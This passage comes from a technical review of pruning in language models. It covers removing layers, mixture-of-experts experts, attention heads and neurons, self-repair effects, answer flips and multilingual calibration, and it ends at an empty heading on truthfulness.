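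Both models scored higher in other experiments. The pruned Llama reached 60.1% on GSM8K after training on Dolci, a general collection of about 90,000 prompts answered by the original model. Training on GSM8K solutions was supposed to favor that test but produced a lower score. The solutions covered only about 7,500 different problems, which may be too few to repair a damaged network. Mistral did better when the experiment removed seven layers instead of eight. It reached about 18% after training on Dolci and 28.5% after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Its score fell sharply when the reinforcement learning went on for more than about 1,500 steps.

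One-token arithmetic also recovered only in part, with Llama ending at about 50%, against 60% before pruning. This partial recovery suggests that the loss had more than one cause. Some of the ability came back quickly enough to suggest that pruning had only cut it off from the output. The rest did not return with any kind of training that Shrestha and colleagues tried, though they don't claim that recovery is impossible. With only two layers removed, their models kept about 85–90% of their performance and ran 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast, which means that much of the damage came from removing further layers.

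### The Minitron checkpoint

A pruned model may need far more training than one processor can provide. NVIDIA had already done such training for Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, which it made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and then distilling the pruned model on about 94 billion tokens. Distillation trains a model to match another model's predictions, in this case those of the unpruned original.

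Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned this checkpoint on Dolci and measured 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, which they report as 49% and 34% of the original scores. The GSM8K retention implies an original score of about 49%, so the baseline must be a different model from the Llama chat version that scored 79.3%. On one-token arithmetic, they report that pruning cut accuracy from 58% to 13%, close to guessing, and neither the distillation nor the fine-tuning restored it.

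The Minitron result is weaker evidence than the size of the training run suggests. Minitron lost twice as large a share of its layers as the other models, and NVIDIA chose the layers and the data differently. The public checkpoint also comes from the middle of NVIDIA's process, and NVIDIA reports stronger results after later stages, which included fine-tuning on mathematics and code. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge all of this and treat the result as only suggestive. General distillation on 94 billion tokens did not by itself restore arithmetic after the model lost half its layers, but other training might.

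### Removing experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses the experts for each token and gives each one a gate value, which sets how much its output counts. Removing half the experts nearly halves the memory the model needs but not the computation per token, and it leaves the number of layers unchanged.

Counting how often the router uses each expert is a poor guide to which ones to delete. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, proposed the score

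Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) · ‖fⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens x that reach expert j

where g is the gate value and f the expert's output. Suppose expert A handles 1,000 of 10,000 tokens and contributes 1 to each, while expert B handles ten tokens and contributes 5 to each. The totals are 1,000 and 50, so a method based on totals deletes B. REAP compares the averages, 1 and 5, and deletes A. This protects rare specialists that a score like Wanda's would dilute away, provided that the calibration text contains the inputs they specialize in.

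Lasby and colleagues compared REAP with methods that merge similar experts into one, including HC-SMoE. When they cut Qwen3-30B to half its experts, the results depended heavily on the choice of test.

| Test | Original | REAP | HC-SMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 72.1 | 50.3 | 54.2 |
| Code | 55.8 | 54.1 | 36.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 | 85.7 | 72.8 |
| Creative writing | 81.1 | 71.8 | 0.8 |

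A developer who looked only at multiple-choice scores would have picked the merged model, which scored almost nothing for creative writing.

REAP's column shows the opposite gap from the one found with layers. The pruned model kept 97% of its code score but only 70% of its multiple-choice score, largely because of the calibration data. Lasby and colleagues pruned a separate copy for each kind of written task, using examples of that task, and the multiple-choice score comes from the copy calibrated on code. When they calibrated on C4 instead, multiple-choice scores improved slightly, but code accuracy collapsed, in some cases to zero. None of these models kept all the abilities in the table.

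*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) found the same trade-off in newer models. Removing half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B caused no statistically detectable loss on the main coding test, and nearly all the damage was to abilities outside coding. The best method for choosing which experts to remove differed between the two models, and the one that worked best on Gemma made Qwen collapse under heavier pruning.

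Removing experts can harm performance on some written tasks much more than on others. After REAP removed half the experts from Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion weights, its average coding score fell only from 63.1 to 62.4, and its score for fixing bugs in real software rose from 55.4 to 57.6. But its score for using tools over several turns of conversation fell from 35.5 to 16.4.

### The gap when calibration covers every task

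Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, tested REAP on five tasks from the web-hosting company Hostinger, where both work. They calibrated on real examples from all five tasks in about equal amounts, so a lack of relevant calibration text can't easily explain differences between the tasks. In three tasks, the model gives a short label or name. In the other two, it writes either a sentence or two about a web domain or a complete marketing email in HTML. After REAP removed half its experts, Qwen3-30B kept 99.1% of its average score on the first three tasks and 70.3% on the other two. With REAM, a merging method, it kept 98.2% and 51.8%.

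The gap does appear in expert pruning, but it isn't between choosing and writing here, because the model writes its answers to the short tasks too, typically in 11 to 24 tokens. For two of those tasks, the program also blocks any token that would break the required format, which prevents one kind of failure. Length doesn't fully explain the gap either. The domain descriptions are typically about 20 tokens long, as short as the labels, but the share that passed still fell from 93.5% to 71.3% after pruning. One common fault was copying the opening words of the English instructions into an answer in another language, as in "This dominio es". This happened in 3.3% of non-English answers before pruning and 17.0% afterwards.

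About 92% of the loss in the email scores came from answers that broke a basic requirement, such as a layout that fits a phone screen, and so received no points. Emails that met every requirement scored 76.5 on average, compared with 79.2 before pruning. After pruning, 102 of 2,000 answers ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 6 from the original model. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes a reasoning model, cut to 64 of its 256 experts per layer, that also repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

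With failures like these, which model scores higher can depend on the scoring rules. Under Hostinger's own rules, the original Qwen3-30B scored 26.1 on emails and the half-pruned model scored 37.7, mainly because the original often left out the outer HTML tag and got zero when it did. When Rasymas and Kvedaras relaxed that rule and one about unsubscribe links, the original scored 70.2 and the pruned model 45.3.

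## Experiments that remove attention heads or neurons

A layer contains dozens of attention heads and thousands of neurons, so deleting the whole layer reveals little about what any one of them does. Many researchers have removed heads and neurons one at a time or in small groups instead. Some wanted a smaller model, while others were looking for the parts responsible for one ability, such as finding a sentence in a long document or writing code.

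### What a head computes and how to remove it

To form its weighted average, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current token, and a key and a value vector from the stream at every position so far. It compares the query with each key to set the attention weights, then uses those weights to average the values:

output = W_O Σᵢ αᵢ W_V xᵢ, with αᵢ = softmaxᵢ( (W_Q q) · (W_K xᵢ) / √d )

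Here q is the stream at the current token, xᵢ is the stream at token i, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights αᵢ add up to 1. If one earlier token has a weight of 0.95, the head copies almost all of its information from that token.

Zeroing a head replaces its output with zeros, while deleting it removes its matrices from the model. *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping*, by Yu, An and colleagues, describes deleting a head as removing its query, key and value matrices and the matching columns of the output matrix. Deleting a neuron removes one row of the matrix that reads from the residual stream and one column of the matrix that writes to it. Deletion and zeroing have the same effect on the text the model produces, but only deletion saves memory. In many recent models, several heads share keys and values, which makes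 it harder to delete one head alone.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on an unrelated text. The choice matters when the output is nearly constant. Suppose a head adds 5.1 to one coordinate in questions and 4.9 in statements, which are equally common. Mean ablation makes the head add 5.0 in both cases, which removes only the distinction between them. Setting the output to zero also removes the constant 5. The later layers learned their weights with that constant present, so zeroing can do far more damage than losing the distinction alone. Pruning does the same damage as zeroing unless the method adds the average back.

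### Early results on single heads

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed the heads of an English–French translation model one at a time. Of the 96 heads in the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence, only 8 significantly changed the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation. For 4 of those 8, removing the head improved the score. No single removal changed the original score of 36.05 by more than 0.53.

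These results suggest that over 90% of the encoder's heads are dispensable, but only when they are removed one at a time. When Michel and colleagues removed 80% of the encoder's heads together, BLEU fell to about 30. They could remove about 20% of all the heads in the translation model, or 40% of those in BERT, before performance dropped sharply. One would expect this difference between removing one head and removing many if some heads duplicate the work of others. Most layers worked with a single head, but a few needed several. Cutting the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence down to one head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points.

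Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model, which lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15 points. The heads that remained longest during pruning tended to have recognizable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. One head in the first layer attended mostly to the rarest words in the sentence.

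The two studies' results probably differ in large part because of training. Michel and colleagues left the remaining weights unchanged, while Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder as they removed its heads. They froze the decoder so that it couldn't compensate for the deleted heads, but the surviving encoder heads could. Their result shows that ten heads are enough for this encoder after retraining, but it doesn't show that the other 38 were doing nothing before they were removed.

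Removing a minority of attention heads can almost completely eliminate some abilities in newer language models. In *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, Liu and Liu (2025) removed a quarter of the heads from LLaMA3.1-8B without retraining, using several existing importance scores and their own method, HARP.

| Method | Weights removed | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.6 | 49.7 |
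| Magnitude | 4.8% | 57.1 | 2.6 |
| LLM-Pruner | 4.8% | 55.3 | 2.6 |
| Wanda, adapted to heads | 4.8% | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| FLAP | 4.8% | 56.4 | 0.8 |
| HARP | 3.3% | 61.5 | 36.2 |

The four existing methods deleted less than a twentieth of the model, which then kept 64–81% of its TriviaQA score but at most 5% of its GSM8K score. Jin and colleagues found that deleting individual weights damages the recall of facts first. Here recall held up better than arithmetic, perhaps because the methods left all the feed-forward blocks in place. GSM8K also requires much longer answers, so the larger drop may not be due to arithmetic alone.

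HARP works on the top eight layers and deletes only the queries and keys. Each token then passes its own value through the output matrix, and a scaling factor chosen by perplexity adjusts the size of the result. The heads can no longer move information between tokens, but they keep part of their function. Some of HARP's advantage may come from deleting less. When Liu and Liu also pruned feed-forward weights to reach 4.8%, the GSM8K score was 31.8, still far higher than the others.

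### Retrieval heads and induction heads

Attention heads with a narrow function can be hard to find with broad tests. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu et al., 2024) studies retrieval heads, which attend to a relevant passage earlier in the text and carry its information into the answer. It uses a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must report the content of one out-of-place sentence in a long document.

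Masking the top retrieval heads of a Llama 2 model trained for long texts sharply reduced its test performance. The model still wrote answers but made up their content. Masking random non-retrieval heads had no effect on test performance. Versions of a model with further training used the same retrieval heads as the original, so these heads seem to form early and stay in place.

The contrast between retrieval heads and random heads is less clear on other tasks. *DeCoRe* (2024) masked increasing numbers of heads in Llama3-8B-Instruct and scored how well its summaries kept to the facts. It reports that the score fell steeply as retrieval heads were masked, and more gradually and much more variably as random heads were masked. The correlation between the number of masked heads and the score was −0.93 for retrieval heads and −0.94 for random heads. Like the Junk DNA correlations, these values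 measure how steadily a score falls, not how far. Random heads evidently still contribute something to using a text faithfully, even if a search for one planted sentence doesn't reveal it.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) offers indirect support for the role of retrieval heads. Its method, RetMask, masks these heads to produce worse answers, then trains the intact model to prefer its normal answers to the worse ones. Performance on long texts improved in four models from three families.

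Induction heads do a simpler kind of copying. If the text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, an induction head attends to the token after the first "Mr" and raises the probability of "Dursley". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) connects this mechanism to learning from examples in the prompt. If that is right, removing induction heads should harm a model's ability to continue patterns in the prompt more than its ability to recall facts, so a test of stored knowledge could miss most of the damage.

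### Self-repair

Even a head with an important job may appear useless when researchers remove it, because later parts of the network can compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such compensation in a seven-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways: how much its output directly raised the logit of the model's answer, and how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer.

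For most layers and prompts, the ablation had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution. It should have had at least as large an effect, since it removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In the paper's examples, when an entire attention layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed much more to the answer than before, and some feed-forward layers that normally lowered the answer's logit lowered it less. On average, this compensation was only partial. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, doesn't explain it, because the model was trained without dropout.

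Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads and on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

where Δ is the change caused by ablation. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the network made up 60% of the loss.

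"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" ablated each attention head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text. Many heads in the later layers of this and other models showed self-repair, meaning that the rest of the network compensated for some of the loss. For the same head, the network might compensate for nearly all of the loss on one token and very little on another. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose above its value before the ablation.

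A model can compensate for the removal of attention heads without backups taking over their job. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined a task in which three "name mover" heads copy a person's name to the output. Other heads, called negative heads, lower the logit of a name that earlier parts of the network have already predicted. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads, which raise the name's logit after the ablation, also contributed.

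Part of the compensation comes from arithmetic at the end of the network. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the stream to a standard size, a step called layer normalization. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. If r is the ratio of the old scaling factor to the new one, and the head wrote only to the final stream, the change in the correct token's logit is

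Δlogit = (r − 1) · logit + r · Δ(direct effect)

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and r = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, compared with −0.5 without rescaling. A 2% rescaling therefore appears to repair more than half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30% of self-repair.

But rescaling raises the logits of competing tokens too. Suppose a wrong token had a logit of 14.8 and the ablated head didn't affect it. After the ablation, the correct token has a logit of 14.79 and the wrong one has 14.8 × 1.02 = 15.10. The wrong token's logit is now higher by 0.31, compared with 0.30 without rescaling. So some of the measured repair doesn't help the model produce the correct token.

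Self-repair can distort a ranking of heads. Suppose head A has a direct effect of 0.5 and head B has a direct effect of 0.3. When A is removed, later parts of the model make up for 0.3 of its effect, but nothing makes up for B. Ablating each head alone gives a loss of 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, so a pruning method that ranks heads by these losses would delete A first. If it then deletes the parts that compensate for A, the model loses the other 0.3, plus whatever those parts contributed in the intact model.

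### Removing one skill

Some researchers prune a model to make it worse at one thing. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to predict computer code while preserving performance on the Pile, a large collection of mostly ordinary text. They filtered out most of the Pile's own code for this purpose. Each neuron n gets the score

score(n) = importance on code / (importance on the Pile + ε)

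where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They tried four measures of importance: how often the neuron is active, its average absolute activation, its root-mean-square activation and its standard deviation. Average absolute activation was the most reliable. A neuron with an average of 0.8 on code and 0.1 on the Pile scores about 8. Another with 2.0 on code and 1.0 on the Pile scores only about 2, so the method deletes the more specialized neuron first, although the other one is more active on code.

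At each step they deleted the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, then recomputed the scores. Recomputing helps because a backup neuron may become active after an earlier deletion. This method gave slightly better results than deleting the neurons in a single step.

In the largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion weights, pruning that cut accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on the Pile by 20%. When the loss on the Pile was limited to 5%, pruning cut accuracy on code by about 35%. Coding ability is therefore partly separable from other skills, but removing most of it also does considerable damage elsewhere. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

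Both accuracies measure how often the model predicts the next token correctly. Many tokens in a program, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, are easy to predict, so a model may lose the ability to write working programs well before its accuracy falls by 80%. A small drop in accuracy on the Pile could also hide a large loss in a narrower skill such as arithmetic.

Pochinkov and Schoots also deleted attention neurons, the individual coordinates of a head's output before it passes through W_O. The table gives the largest gap between the percentage drops in accuracy on code and on the Pile, so higher values mean better separation.

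| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Removing feed-forward neurons separated the skills better than removing attention neurons in every model except Pythia. Pythia is the only one of the four models trained without dropout, but it differs from the others in many ways, so dropout may not be the reason. Removing entire heads worked worse than removing either kind of neuron.

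The spillover occurs partly because a neuron may serve several skills. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) looked at two neurons in a small Gemma model that responded strongly to programming keywords. Both also responded to numbers, so deleting them to remove coding ability would also remove something the model uses in mathematics.

Their alternative, Neuron Adjust, leaves the neurons in place and changes activations that look typical of the unwanted skill while the model runs. Suppose that skill is coding, and a neuron's input averages 4 on code and 1 on mathematics, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A value of 5 is one standard deviation above the mean for code, which corresponds to 1.5 on mathematics. The method reflects 1.5 around the mathematics mean of 1 and uses the result, 0.5, in place of 5. It makes this change with a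 probability that depends on how much more typical the value is of code than of mathematics. Values that look typical of mathematics stay as they are.

A second method, Key Space Detection, records the range of each neuron's activation in a layer while the model processes examples of the unwanted skill. If a new prompt's activations all fall within these ranges, the program stops and prints a message that the query is invalid. The method cut performance on the unwanted skill by more than 80% in most tests, while performance on other skills and MMLU fell by less than 10%.

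This method separates skills much more cleanly than pruning does, but it leaves the skill intact in the weights and uses a filter to keep it from reaching the output. It shows that a model's activations differ enough to tell a coding question from a mathematics question, but not that different neurons answer them. Li and colleagues reported the best of three runs for each experiment, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

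### Task-specific neurons

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, started with models that already specialize: the mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5, each with 1.5 or 7 billion weights. They compared each neuron's average activation on the model's target task with its average on reading-comprehension questions and everyday conversation:

score = (target mean − comparison mean) / standard deviation

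Removing the highest-scoring 10% or so of feed-forward neurons made the models fail completely at their target task, and removing the top 5% nearly did the same. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons did much less harm. The mathematics figures below are from GSM8K and the code figures are from HumanEval.

| Lowest-scoring neurons removed | Mathematics 7B | Mathematics 1.5B | Code 7B | Code 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
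| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| 30% | 68.7 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 19.5 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |

At 35% removal, the larger models kept 61% of their mathematics score and 51% of their code score. The smaller models kept only 27% and 11%, so the claim that substantial ability survives applies mainly to the larger models. At every removal level, removing random neurons reduced performance more than removing the lowest-scoring ones, which shows that the scoring helps identify less important neurons.

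The best evidence for specialization comes from the comparison tasks. Removing the highest-scoring neurons ruined mathematics or coding but left the answers to the other questions fairly similar to the original model's. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons changed those answers the most. If the highest-scoring neurons were important for everything, removing them should have ruined the comparison tasks too. However, Siam and colleagues measured similarity of wording and meaning on the comparison tasks, not correctness, and an answer that names the wrong person can still be very similar to the right one.

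The study also doesn't show that mathematics and coding use different neurons. The researchers left code out of the comparison for the mathematics models, and mathematics out of the comparison for the coding models, because the two skills may share structure. A neuron they call specific to mathematics might therefore be used for any task with symbols and steps.

They point out a limitation of the score. A neuron with an average activation of 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on conversation gets the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4, if their standard deviations are equal. The first is five times as active on mathematics, but the method may delete both. The ratio used by Pochinkov and Schoots would distinguish them, giving 0.63 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Deleting many neurons of the first kind probably explains part of the decline in the table.

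Pruning also damaged the model's ability to stop generating text. With 30% of its neurons removed, the 7B mathematics model fell into endless repetition on 99.7% of the problems, yet it still got 68.7% of them right. It usually wrote the answer in the required form and then kept producing symbols. A stopping rule in the program could fix that failure. At higher levels of pruning, more of the loops began before the model reached an answer, and a stopping rule would not help with those.

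Neurons that serve several tasks are also a problem for ordinary pruning, which tries to preserve all of a model's abilities. Yu, An and colleagues grouped neurons by the kinds of text they respond to, pruned each group separately and protected neurons that mattered for several kinds of text. Adding this to the FLAP method at 30% sparsity raised Llama 2 7B's average on seven multiple-choice tests from 50.9% to 59.4%. The method also removes fewer weights from some layers than from others, so the gain may not come from the grouping alone. With Llama 1 7B at 40% sparsity, the average rose from 52.5% to 53.8% even though perplexity got slightly worse, from 10.16 to 10.31.

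### Head ablation as a guide to pruning weights

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, used head ablation to choose which individual weights to delete, rather than to remove whole heads. Their method, Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP), masks each head in turn and measures how much the loss rises on a few hundred reasoning problems. It converts these measurements to factors between 1 and 10, multiplies the magnitude of every weight in a head by that head's factor, and deletes the weights with the smallest products. Feed-forward weights don't belong to a head, so they get the average factor of the heads in their layer.

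The only other pruning method in the comparison was Wanda. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer:

| Sparsity and method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 | 6.23 |
| 10%, Wanda | 59.5 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 8.37 |
| 10%, CAP | 71.5 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 8.44 |
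| 20%, Wanda | 72.1 | 60.5 | 43.9 | 8.70 |
| 20%, CAP | 65.4 | 63.1 | 70.8 | 9.57 |
| 50%, Wanda | 1.7 | 51.7 | 8.5 | 55.6 |
| 50%, CAP | 0.5 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 428.2 |

At up to 20% sparsity, CAP did better than Wanda in five of six comparisons on Llama-3, with one very large gain on ARC-Challenge. On Mistral-7B it did better in four of six, but no difference was larger than 1.5 points. At 50% sparsity, CAP did better than Wanda on all three tests with Mistral-7B, but its performance collapsed with Llama-3.

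It is doubtful how much these results reflect reasoning. The model's GSM8K score rose from 59.5 to 72.1 when Wanda deleted twice as many weights, which is hard to explain as an improvement in mathematics. At 50% sparsity, the model pruned with CAP scored 6.9% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50%. The scoring program accepts only a final line in a set format, so the model must usually have failed to produce one. Some of the differences at lower sparsity could also come from answer format. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that final-answer accuracy can't separate sound reasoning from a failure to present the result.

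The study also lacks a comparison with plain magnitude pruning. CAP is magnitude pruning with extra protection for some heads and layers, so without that baseline we can't tell how much the head scores contribute. Within a feed-forward matrix, every weight has the same factor, so CAP ranks weights by size alone. That may be why it fails so badly at 50% sparsity on Llama-3, a family in which deleting the smaller half of the weights is known to ruin the model. When Sheth and colleagues used the same scores to delete whole heads, a few mistaken deletions sharply worsened both perplexity and accuracy. Self-repair makes such mistakes more likely, because CAP masks one head at a time while that head's backups are still in place.

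## Broad evaluations of pruned models

Some researchers remove specific heads or neurons to test a hypothesis about what those parts do. Others prune a model by a standard method and run many tests to look for unintended changes. These broad evaluations have found changes even when the average score stayed about the same.

### Answers that flip

A pruned model can keep the same accuracy while getting different questions right. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after pruning. Ten of its right answers may have become wrong and ten of its wrong answers right, so its results would have changed on 20 questions. Someone who relied on the original model for the 70 questions it answered correctly would now get a wrong answer to one in seven of them.

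Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changes flips. They don't count changes from one wrong answer to another; including them would have raised their totals on MMLU by 43%. The two-by-two table of results in *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) shows that accuracy alone puts only a loose limit on flips. If both models score 70% on a 100-question test, they may agree on every question, or they may share only 40 right answers and differ on the other 60 questions.

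When Dutta and colleagues pruned Llama 2 13B with Wanda, its MMLU accuracy barely changed, but flips increased steadily with sparsity. When they removed the model's last layers instead, flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed. So in the layer-removal experiments of Gromov and colleagues, the number of changed answers probably grew even where MMLU scores stayed flat.

Gains and losses nearly cancel because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so small disturbances change those answers more often. This largely offsets the fact that a wrong answer on a four-option test has only one way to become right. On MMLU, the gap in probability between Llama 2 70B's first and second choices averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. In Llama 2 13B, 4-bit quantization changed 6.1% of the right answers and 14.4% of the wrong ones. Applied to 1,000 questions,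 half of them answered correctly at first, those rates would turn about 30 right answers wrong and change 72 wrong answers. If a third of the 72 became right, the model would gain 24 correct answers. Its score would fall by only 0.6 points, although 54 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

This also means that many flips happen on questions where the model was close to undecided, so those flips are weak evidence of lost knowledge. Flips may still matter to users. Dutta and colleagues found that quantized models with many flips also did worse in two-turn conversations judged by GPT-4.

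Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted flips at the level of tokens. Both models read the same text, and a flip occurs wherever their most probable next tokens differ. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the flip rate closely matched the total variation,

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

which is the amount of probability that moved from some tokens to others. The median ratio between the two was 1.05. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was less reliable for comparing results on different texts, because it grows roughly with the square of a small change. Moving 40% of the probability at one token in 100 gives about the same average divergence as moving 4% at every token, yet ten times as much probability moves in the second case.

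None of these measures shows whether the changes are harmful. In Gemma 3 4B, magnitude pruning and Wanda produced the same divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate, but the magnitude-pruned model lost 33.3 points of accuracy while the Wanda-pruned model gained 4.8.

Some answers also change without any compression. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) counts the flips that occur when someone restarts the server with the same settings, switches the low-level code or changes how many requests run together (the batch size). It cites a report that accuracy can vary by up to 9% depending on the batch size and the type and number of processors. A flip count for a pruned model is therefore hard to interpret without a second run of the original.

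### Pruning models that know several languages

The Arabic and Swahili perplexities in the discussion of calibration data come from a much larger evaluation by Kurz and colleagues. They pruned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights and Aya 23 models with 8 and 35 billion, using Wanda and SparseGPT at 50% sparsity. The calibration text was in Arabic, German, English, Spanish, Russian, Swahili or Chinese, and each calibration set contained 512 segments of 1,024 tokens from mC4, a multilingual collection of web pages. For the main results on the 8-billion-weight models, they repeated each pruning five times with different calibration samples.

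Even with calibration in the target language, pruning removed much more knowledge than the perplexity suggested. In MKQA, the model answers factual questions without a source to consult, and the F1 score measures how much its answer overlaps with the correct one. The table compares Llama 3 8B before and after pruning with Wanda, using calibration data in the language of each test.

| Language | Perplexity | MKQA score | Retention |
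|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 → 16.5 | 38.6 → 20.4 | 53% |
| Spanish | 12.9 → 19.2 | 27.4 → 12.6 | 46% |
| Russian | 9.2 → 15.0 | 16.6 → 5.7 | 34% |
| German | 10.7 → 16.8 | 27.0 → 6.0 | 22% |
| Arabic | 13.7 → 30.1 | 9.1 → 0.5 | 5% |

Perplexity rose by about 60% in both English and German, but the model kept more than half of its MKQA score in English and less than a quarter in German. With Wanda, the German score never exceeded 6.6, whichever language was used for calibration.

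On the multiple-choice tests, calibrating in the target language helped more often than the main finding suggests. It gave the best result in 58% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 46% for Aya 23 8B, compared with the 14% expected if all seven languages were equally good. However, many of the differences are smaller than the margin of error, and some favor calibrating in another language. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, Wanda-pruned Llama 3 8B scored 57.3% in Spanish after calibration in German and 55.1% after calibration in Spanish, while the unpruned model scored 72.2%. The patterns in the smaller models did not consistently hold in the larger ones.

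Calibrating on a mixture of languages may work better than calibrating on the target language alone. Kurz and colleagues found no clear pattern in which combinations worked, but in their SparseGPT results, a mixture of all seven languages beat the same amount of target-language text on Belebele in all six languages tested. The gain was about one point in German, Spanish and Russian, which is within the margin of error, but nine points in English and fifteen in Chinese.

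The English scores also show a problem with the tests. Before pruning, Llama 3 8B scored 42.1% on Belebele in English, far below its 66.1% in German. After pruning with Wanda and English calibration, its English Belebele score rose to 69.5%, and its English MMLU score rose from 31.4% to 40.9%. Deleting half the weights is unlikely to have improved the model's English that much. The original model probably had trouble with the test format, so some of the other score changes may also reflect format more than knowledge.

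### What changed inside the multilingual models

Kurz and colleagues compared the pruned and original models to explain why the pruned models lost knowledge despite low perplexity. They examined the vectors that layers produce, the weights that pruning deletes, and the activity of single neurons.

For the vectors, they averaged each layer's output over many prompts in one language and did the same for five others. A singular value decomposition of these averages finds the few directions along which the languages differ. If the columns of Mₛ are those directions, the vector e for any prompt splits into a language-specific part s and a remainder a:

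s = MₛMₛᵀe, a = e − s

For example, if languages differ only in the first coordinate, the vector (4, 1, 2) splits into a language-specific part s = (4, 0, 0) and a remainder a = (0, 1, 2). Kurz and colleagues ran the same 900 Belebele items in all six languages through Llama 3 8B before and after pruning it with SparseGPT. Calibrating in the target language reduced the change in s, especially in the early and final layers. The change in a was about the same whichever calibration language they used, and it was largest in the middle layers.

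They take *a* to contain the knowledge and reasoning that languages share, which would explain why the choice of calibration language helps those abilities so little. But *a* is what remains of a vector of 4,096 numbers after removing at most six directions, so it also includes topic, style and anything else the layer computes. Most of the damage would probably be in *a* anyway, because it covers nearly the whole vector.

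Kurz and colleagues compared the deleted weights using intersection over union, the number of weights that two prunings both delete divided by the number that at least one deletes. Two random halves of a matrix would score about 0.33. In the first layer, the query, key and value matrices scored above 0.95 across German, English and Chinese calibration data. Deletions in the matrix that writes the attention output to the residual stream varied much more, even between samples of the same language. Kurz and colleagues conclude that pruning does not easily identify the essential weights there. Alternatively, many weights in that matrix may have almost equal pruning scores, and it may matter little which are deleted.

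For neurons, they calculated how evenly each one's activity is spread over the languages:

LAPE = −Σₖ p̃ₖ log p̃ₖ

Here p̃ₖ is the neuron's probability of being active in language k, divided by the sum of these probabilities over all languages. A neuron active in only one of seven languages scores 0, and one equally active in all seven scores log 7, or about 1.95. Pruning most disturbed the activity of the low-scoring, language-specific neurons, which are rarely active but tend to have large outputs when they are. The average size of neurons' outputs hardly changed.

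This finding seems to conflict with the claim that pruning preserves language-specific features. Both can be true if frequently active neurons carry the main differences between languages, while rarer neurons carry details such as uncommon words. The finding also fits the low scores that pruning methods tend to give rarely active inputs. But all three comparisons are correlations, and nobody repaired the disturbed neurons to see whether the lost answers came back.

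### Truthfulness and invented content

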